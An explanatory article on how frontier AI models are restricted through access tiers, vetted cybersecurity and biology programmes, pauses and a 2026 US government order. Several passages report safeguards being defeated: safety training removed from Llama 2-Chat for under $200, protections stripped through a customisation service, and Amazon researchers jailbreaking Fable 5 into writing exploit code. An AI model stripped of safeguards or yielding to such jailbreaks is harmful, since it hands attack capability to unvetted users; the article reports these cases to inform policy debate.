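# Tiered and gated access to frontier AI models, pauses and government-only programmes

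## What does it mean to restrict a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Companies and governments can limit who may use such a model through approval schemes and customer tiers. They can also limit development itself through pauses and treaties. A licence, meaning official permission required by law, can limit either use or development.

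Both approaches drew attention in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic limited one model to selected organisations, and on 12 June the US Commerce Secretary ordered it to cut off every foreign national from two newer models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. In August Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, argued in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments should act now if they want to be able to halt frontier training later.

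### Weights, services and safeguards

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers set these weights by repeatedly giving the model some text, having it predict what comes next, and adjusting the weights to make the right prediction more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Further training makes a model follow instructions but refuse certain ones.

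The finished weights are a file. Barnett puts the leading openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Making the file is the expensive part, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), while only a few are needed to run it afterwards.

A developer can release a model's weights, or keep them on its own servers and let people use the model remotely. In the second case, a person sends requests through a web page, or a program sends them through an application programming interface (API), and only the answers come back. Users can therefore run the model without getting the information needed to copy or alter it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name and compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

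Releasing only part of the information does not achieve the same thing. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft worried about offensive output, so it published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, while the rest could not use it at all.

Safeguards are measures that block or reroute dangerous requests. A model's tendency to refuse such requests is learned in training and stored in its weights. Classifiers are separate programs that inspect requests and answers. Other safeguards are procedural, such as checking who customers are and what they want the model for.

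A model has open weights when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call this open source, though *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves "fully open" for releases that include the source code, the training data and all other components. The weights matter most for access, because anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

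### The ladder of access

There are many arrangements between secrecy and publication. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted them into six levels, mostly by technical form: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort by user and purpose instead. That fits the present better. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their frontier weights to themselves, so the thing that changes from one of their models to the next is who may log in. A ladder by user, from narrowest to widest, looks like this:

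| Rung | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and AI agents | Change, limit or retire the model at will |
| Government preview | Officials who examine the model before release | Alter the model or delay its release; set the terms, if the preview is voluntary |
| Vetted partners | Organisations that the developer has picked or approved | Monitor, throttle and revoke, and enforce a contract |
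| Registered users | People who have identified themselves and stated a purpose | Monitor, throttle and revoke, account by account |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | Monitor, throttle and revoke, though a banned user may return under another name |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing, for copies that people already have |

Throttling a user means capping how much they can ask of the model in a given time, and revoking access means closing their account. A developer that hosts its model can also patch it, which changes the safeguards for every user at once. The same model can be offered at several levels of access, with weaker safeguards for some users than for others, so an access tier means a class of users who get the same model, features and safeguards on the same conditions.

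These powers have had some use in practice. In a submission to a US government inquiry, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for cyber operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI would never have seen them. This is OpenAI's own account, and it covers only the abusers it noticed.

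Gating can also fail to keep unapproved people out. Approved users can share passwords or screens, as Solaiman points out, and those who have the weights can pass them on. In 2022 Stability AI began with a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, but an unreliable one once people can download the model.

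Releasing a model's weights openly differs from every earlier step because the developer cannot reverse it. Toh and Jain note that anyone who holds the file can retrain the model, remove its safety measures, connect it to other software and redistribute the result, all without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Other researchers removed protections from a closed model through its developer's customisation service, but in that case the developer could detect the attack and close the account.

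Outsiders know least about the most closed systems. In Solaiman's extreme case, only a select group inside the developer knows the system exists, even after training has finished. Companies publish some facts about their internal use of AI, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a study of how AI companies pass their own work to AI agents, describes these disclosures as voluntary, sporadic and measured differently by each company.

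### Building, using and knowing

Restricting an AI model can mean putting limits on building it, using it or knowing about it, and people often confuse the three. To see the difference, suppose a company has the chips and staff to train a model, Heron, that can find serious security flaws in the software of banks and hospitals.

If a rule stops the company from training Heron and also covers everyone else who could train such a model, nobody holds the capability. If it binds only this company, a rival may build an equivalent a year later, in which case the rule would have changed who holds the capability without preventing it. A pause is a rule of this kind, a temporary halt or limit on developing more capable models. It need not affect existing models. In the regime Barnett describes, states would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power, and people would keep using today's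 models.

Now suppose the company trains Heron and gives access only to forty security firms. The company and those firms have the capability, and so does anyone who steals the model file. If a firm misbehaves, the company can cut it off the same afternoon. The company's own engineers can still use Heron as they like, including to build its successor, unless another rule restricts internal use.

Finally, suppose the company trains Heron, uses it internally and tells nobody. Only the company has the model, as with any unreleased model, but the hospitals don't know they have a reason to hurry their repairs, and legislators don't know there is anything to object to. Secrecy by itself doesn't limit what the holder does with the model, and it prevents other people from responding.

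The terms of access can also be secret. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the government may get voluntary access to certain models before any other partner, but the threshold for which models qualify is classified. RUSI contrasts this with European law, under which officials may demand access to models using published powers.

The three limits can combine. A state could ban everyone from training a model like Heron, exempt its own defence ministry, and classify the ministry's work. The ministry would then have a capability that, as far as the public could tell, nobody had. Fear of this kind of hidden tier is behind one of the main objections to a pause.

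Whether a restriction comes before or after training matters a good deal for preventing a capability from spreading. Barnett argues that restraining training is much easier than restraining use, because training needs very many chips in one place and use needs few. Other states also could not verify that a trained model had been deleted, because training leaves copies of the weights across many chips and saved versions, and nobody has yet found a way to prove that all of them are gone.

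### From GPT-2 to restricted release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in four sizes but published only the smallest, the first prominent case of a company holding back a language model for safety reasons. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sets out the company's reasons and schedule. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. The smallest version had 124 million parameters (the model's weights, whose number is a rough measure of its size). OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version about nine months after the announcement. During those months, it gave four research institutions early use of the larger models, under a legal agreement or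 through a secure interface, to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

Writing a day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that language researchers' response to the decision was largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity.

OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse during the nine months, which helped persuade it to publish the rest. This finding cannot show that the delay prevented anything. OpenAI had monitored public forums, where the few people discussing misuse showed little technical skill, and it conceded that it could not observe state-backed groups in the same way. It also soon lost sole control of the capability. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and chose not to publish it, while students at Brown University published a similar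 model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the larger versions could not work for long once the method was public.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and sold access to the model. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, most users could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and a service would let the company respond to misuse after release. Access began as a private trial for approved customers, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on the model before it went live. Commercial and safety motives both favoured restricted access from the start, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

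Others moved in the same direction. Solaiman reviewed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while larger ones, especially those from big companies, tended to be closed. Hosted products such as ChatGPT still let anyone with a browser use strong models, often for free, so it became normal for the public to have wide use of a model without access to its weights.

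Restricted release returned on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered Claude Mythos Preview to a group of named partners and over 40 other organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had no plan to make it generally available. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models, while RUSI sees more continuity with GPT-2. Both views are partly right. The reasoning dated from 2019, but the usual alternative to holding a model back then was publishing its weights. By 2026 the alternative was a monitored commercial service, and Anthropic judged even that too open for the time being.

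### Three positions in dispute

Supporters of gated access argue that it can address the danger while development continues. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar cyber capabilities before long, including some who might not deploy them safely. If so, withholding one model from everyone would leave cyber defenders unprepared, while giving it to them first would let them repair their software before such capabilities spread. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the chosen partners, called the restricted release "a reasonable trade-off" on the day it was announced.

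Advocates of a pause answer that a gate restricts customers but lets the developer's most dangerous work continue. The developer still trains the model, uses it, and may use it to build the next one. Barnett considers this last use dangerous in itself, because a model that can automate AI research could drive rapid progress without another large training run. A gate is also imposed only after training, when, on this view, restraint is harder.

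Critics of a pause reply that stopping commercial development would not stop states. If the pause exempted national security, frontier work would move from companies into military and intelligence programmes, where the public sees less and elected bodies have less control. Without that exemption, the parties would be tempted to cheat in secret. Either way, governments would keep a top tier of models for themselves, out of public view. Advocates of a pause can propose a treaty that binds armies as well as companies, but states would then have to open their most secret sites to rivals, and Barnett himself accepts that some may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres and classified research programmes.

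## How do AI companies decide who may use their most capable models?

Anthropic and OpenAI run trusted-access programmes, in which the company vets users and gives those it approves a stronger or less restricted model. Most of these programmes are for cybersecurity, because a model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers find the same flaws. Anthropic also has a newer programme for biologists.

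### From invitation to application

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, began by invitation. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and chose the other participants from organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A blogger at WaveSpeedAI who looked for a way to apply found only a line in Anthropic's documentation: "Access is invitation-only and there is no self-serve sign-up." Open-source maintainers, however, could request access through a separate scheme.

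On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new organisations came from more than fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

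Anthropic chose partners for their reach, since a fix to a widely used operating system protects millions of people. But a regional hospital or a two-person security firm had no obvious way to request access.

OpenAI let people apply for access. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals who verified their identity through an automated process met fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April it added more tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and described the company as focusing less on what models can do and more on who gets to use them.

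The two companies' approaches were more similar than that suggests. Willison (2026) pointed out that a photo of a government ID gave users only the lower level of access at OpenAI, and that anyone who wanted its best security tools had to fill in a further application form. Both companies also gave early access to some of the same large firms. Five of Glasswing's eleven named partners (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) also appear in the list of OpenAI participants in VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

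Both companies then adopted tiered access. In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, into two levels and gave the higher one a more advanced model (Moon, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, 2026). The levels are Daybreak Blue, for defenders, and Daybreak Red, for people who test systems by attacking them. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the original Cyber Verification Program (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The original programme had run alongside Glasswing and given vetted security teams fewer blocks on Anthropic's other models. The merged programme has three tiers, and security teams can apply for any of them.

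### Getting through the gate

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the merged programme's rules as they stood in early December 2026. An applicant signs in to an online portal and applies as an individual or an organisation. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies for everyone. Applicants also describe their security work and how they will use the model.

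The remaining evidence depends on the tier:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply on any paid plan.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply. A testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference.
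- Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. They must show that they have authority to do so, and say what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every one of these applications together with the US government.

Applicants must also secure their own accounts, since a thief who takes over an approved account gets the same access as its owner. For Defense Access, organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, every seven days. From 15 December 2026 they must stop using long-lived keys and adopt phishing-resistant authentication. The higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

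In larger organisations, an administrator must assign approved access to a particular workspace or role before anyone can use it. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. An organisation on Anthropic's developer platform that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until its number of users is back within the limit. Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to serve clients. That permission normally requires that the firm's own staff operate the model and that the client sees only the finished report.

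Some safeguards apply at every tier. No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference, and approval for security work does not loosen the model's restrictions on biology. Anthropic also keeps records of what approved users do. Its Mythos models require 30 days of data retention by default, and the programme normally requires that people be able to review warnings from automated monitoring. Some customers are exempt from retention. Anthropic is preparing a system that would store the data and run the monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure.

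Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, which is the only remedy on the programme's page. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though by December high demand was delaying Red Team reviews.

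### What approved users get

A company can offer approved users the same model with weaker filters or train a different model for them. Anthropic mostly takes the first approach. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two as identical except for the limits on Fable.

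When Fable's classifiers flag a request as risky, a weaker model answers it. In Fable 5.2, which was on sale by late November, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The switch is automatic in most of Anthropic's own applications, but developers who use the API have to set it up themselves.

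The boundary between the two products has shifted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explained that Fable 5.1, released in September, could look for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Outside the restricted fields, the two products perform similarly. On one set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so vetting rather than price determines who uses which.

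OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Most used the ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals from its classifiers. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version trained to be more permissive. OpenAI said this first preview was not meant to be significantly more capable than the ordinary model.

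On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general-purpose flagship, GPT-6 Astra, trained for authorised vulnerability research. Astra refuses some cyber requests, but OpenAI claims that the new model beats it on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Approved customers therefore get a more capable model as well as more permission, and an outsider who tricked Astra into dropping its refusals would still lack the stronger model.

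OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top risk level in its safety framework. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that OpenAI gave the model first to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. Programs must connect from approved networks by default, and OpenAI added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. OpenAI produced the model's performance figures itself, and outsiders have verified few of them so far.

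### One request at four levels of access

Under Anthropic's rules of late 2026, the result of a request to Claude can depend on who is asking. An example is a request to write an exploit for a known flaw in a power grid's control software and then run it on the operator's test network.

An anonymous user with an ordinary account would send the request to Fable 5.2. The classifiers should flag it and route it to Opus 4.8, which has its own cyber safeguards. The user would not get the exploit, but could still get help with patching the flaw or reviewing source code.

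A verified professional with Defense Access could use the model to study the flaw and help confirm that it is real. Developing the exploit requires Red Team Access. Even a Red Team customer would probably be blocked from testing this target, because Anthropic keeps real-time blocks on testing high-risk safety systems at that level, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

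A Glasswing partner with authority to test the grid could do the whole job. When Anthropic merged the programmes, it moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access without requiring new approval for the models they already used. New applicants have to justify the same access case by case.

Anthropic tested how well the tiers separate users. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges, each a cyber operation with several stages, and made five attempts at each challenge under each tier's safeguards:

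| Access | Attempts that the safeguards blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Without safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) treats this figure as the result for Specialized Access. It is almost the same as the Red Team result, so the top tier added nothing measurable on these challenges. Its value lies in the targets it permits. The model also succeeded four times under Defense Access, which shows that the middle tier's safeguards let a few attempts through. However, the test used only ten challenges, all chosen by the company, and did not measure how often each tier blocks legitimate work.

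OpenAI has published a similar comparison using a real flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When asked to write an exploit demonstrating the flaw, the default GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or declined and offered safer help, such as a program that checks which version a site is running. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on the practice server.

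With any gate of this kind, the company can check who a user is much more easily than whether that user has permission to attack a particular address. OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether their work is authorised.

### Access for biologists

Fable 5 rerouted many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which drew a backlash from AI researchers within days, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic replied in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that it had deliberately started with a very broad classifier because refining it first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, with advice from internal and external experts, to let more harmless requests through.

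Rerouting is a particular problem for science because a single study can end up with answers from two different models. IntuitionLabs (2026) advises life scientists to record which model answered each question and to repeat important analyses.

In September Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, an access programme for the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1, which it developed in partnership with the US government. At first researchers could join only by invitation. By mid-November Anthropic was inviting applications from life scientists.

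### Who decides, and whom they leave out

| | Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Cyber Verification Program (since October 2026) | Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | OpenAI |
| Published criteria | Building or maintaining critical software | Identity, type of work and account security, plus proof of testing work for the higher tiers | Identity, defensive work and account security, with stronger checks for the most permissive models |
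| Remedy after a refusal | None, since most members joined by invitation | A new application after seven days | None in OpenAI's description of May 2026 |
| What other users do not get | Mythos Preview itself | Mythos models, exploit development and penetration testing | The Cyber models, and exploit code from the general models |
| Users abroad | Organisations in more than fifteen countries, reportedly including NATO and ENISA | Possible, depending partly on local law and the risk of compelled access | No rule in OpenAI's description of May 2026 |

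The published criteria do not settle every case. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed reasons an organisation might not get access even if its work was genuine: the laws of the place where it operates, the risk that somebody will divert the capability, and the risk that a government will force the organisation to share its access. The page also said that Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. The version from early December gives far more detail about what evidence to submit, including how to prove identity, but omits this list, so foreign applicants reading it would not learn how their location might count against them.

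The US government has a limited but important role under the published rules. It helps review organisations, including foreign ones, for the top tier. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad. The rules do not cover what happens if Anthropic and the government disagree.

### Complaints and replies

Security researchers often encounter the safeguards before they know that a programme exists. One researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), said that Claude blocked legitimate work one morning and Anthropic approved the application to unblock it that afternoon. The researcher was fairly content and thought the system worked as it should once it had identified the user. Independent researchers who need to write exploits are less well served, because Anthropic offers Red Team Access only to organisations.

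Anthropic warns approved members that its classifiers may still block work their tier permits. It has tried to reduce the problem for all users by making the classifiers more precise, and says that those on Fable 5.1 wrongly block harmless cybersecurity requests 60% less often than before. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, than on Fable 5, though penetration testing and exploit writing remained off limits to ordinary users. Both figures come from Anthropic and give little indication of how much legitimate work the safeguards still block.

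Some researchers told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that Daybreak Blue's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has responded to the wider demand for access by offering defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits. IBTimes Australia describes the scheme as a subsidy for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. The credits make access cheaper but do not loosen the restrictions the researchers objected to.

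Anthropic also lets customers benefit from a gated model without giving them direct access to it. In August it let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs. It also began building the model into other companies' security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. By December Anthropic was taking applications for defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. These customers get the repairs but cannot easily use the model for anything else.

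Approved users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. After the US government's order of 12 June, Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

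## How did the US government come to influence who gets access?

Until June 2026 the US government could examine frontier models before release but did not choose who used them. Under President Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let officials do limited safety testing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, several companies agreed in May 2026 to share models earlier and more systematically, but officials were still not blocking releases. In June the Commerce Department forced two models off the market, and by the end of the month officials were reportedly approving OpenAI's early customers one at a time.

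### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic enlarged Project Glasswing. Much of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with the cyber defence of government systems. Section 3 covers the release of new models, and gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme that works roughly like this:

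1. Government agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, makes the designation.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
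4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Developers may decline to take part. The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or any other requirement for official permission to release a model. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so an organisation left off a partner list cannot use the order to challenge its exclusion.

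The order was meant to widen defensive access as well as control it. Under a separate clause, the Department of Homeland Security is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to US officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

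At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

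The letter did not ban Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that night, including US companies with only American staff.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government had approved these users individually, so Commerce could allow them to use the less restricted model while Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, stayed offline.

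On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also wrongly flagged routine coding requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Mythos 5 stayed restricted, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners in the US and abroad.

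Anthropic also made commitments to the government, some of which continued earlier work. It promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, to provide computing power and staff to help test them, and to notify the government of serious jailbreaks. The executive order, issued ten days before the letter, had presented early access as voluntary for developers.

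### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. The release consisted of three models, of which Sol was the most capable. OpenAI had planned to make them generally available immediately, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who those partners were.

Press reports gave the government a larger role than OpenAI's own announcement did. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving each customer's access, and called this the first frontier launch by an American company under a government-managed access list. OpenAI's announcement mentions sharing information about the partners, but not needing approval for each one.

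OpenAI went along with the arrangement but argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* interprets Anthropic's treatment two weeks earlier as an implicit threat that influenced OpenAI's decision to go along. OpenAI gave a different but compatible reason, that a short preview was the best route to wider availability.

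### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Officials usually add a restriction by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. They can avoid that delay by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

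Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, allowing lawyers to check its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that Commerce had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but had barred all foreigners, including those from allied countries. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a power in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

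The ban on access by foreigners inside the United States depends on the idea of a "deemed export". Suppose an American chipmaker shows controlled designs to an engineer in its Texas office who is an Indian citizen and has no permanent residency elsewhere. The designs never leave Texas, but the law treats the company as having exported them to India. The rule applies when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person, so the dispute is over what, if anything, a company releases when somebody uses its model.

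There are three main candidates. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between them, and Harvard Law Review examines the third most closely:

| Possible export | Argument that it counts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself, so a foreign employee who works with them may receive a deemed export | Customers never receive the weights |
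| The model's answers | An answer could contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks | Commerce restricted the models as a whole and did not specify any such answers or items |
| Use of the running model | A foreign user might extract enough from the model to copy its abilities | Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules |

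The strongest argument for treating use as an export is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this with its models. Harvard Law Review replies that the regulations already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the object code that a computer runs, but the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. Commerce also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. Distillation is also laborious and may never happen, so it would be odd to treat it more strictly.

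In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law may not cover such use, but he still thinks the order had a plausible legal framework. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a hosted model as a release.

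Another argument rests on free expression. Export law exempts software that is already widely available, and sanctions law protects "informational materials", in both cases partly to preserve free access to information. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued the government on 23 June, argued that Fable and its answers deserve similar protection. It also argued that using a hosted model is not a release.

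Commerce lifted the controls a week later but did not abandon the legal theory behind them. The letter of 26 June exempted the approved organisations from needing a licence for exports, "including deemed exports", which implies that they would otherwise have needed one. Commerce could therefore try to impose similar controls on another hosted model, although a court might reject them.

Some critics doubt that export controls can work on software. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that enforcement needs physical chokepoints where officials can track goods. This objection applies better to open weights than to hosted models, which have a chokepoint in the developer's servers. Anthropic complied within hours, although it could not separate foreign users from American ones.

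### Gold Eagle and the partner list

The executive order also required a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it with voluntary help from industry. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle collects flaws found by AI models, checks them and removes duplicates. For example, if models at two companies find the same flaw in a hospital's software, the vendor should get one verified report through CISA's disclosure platform instead of two unverified ones.

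Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to repair a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts thought the government had oversold the programme but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

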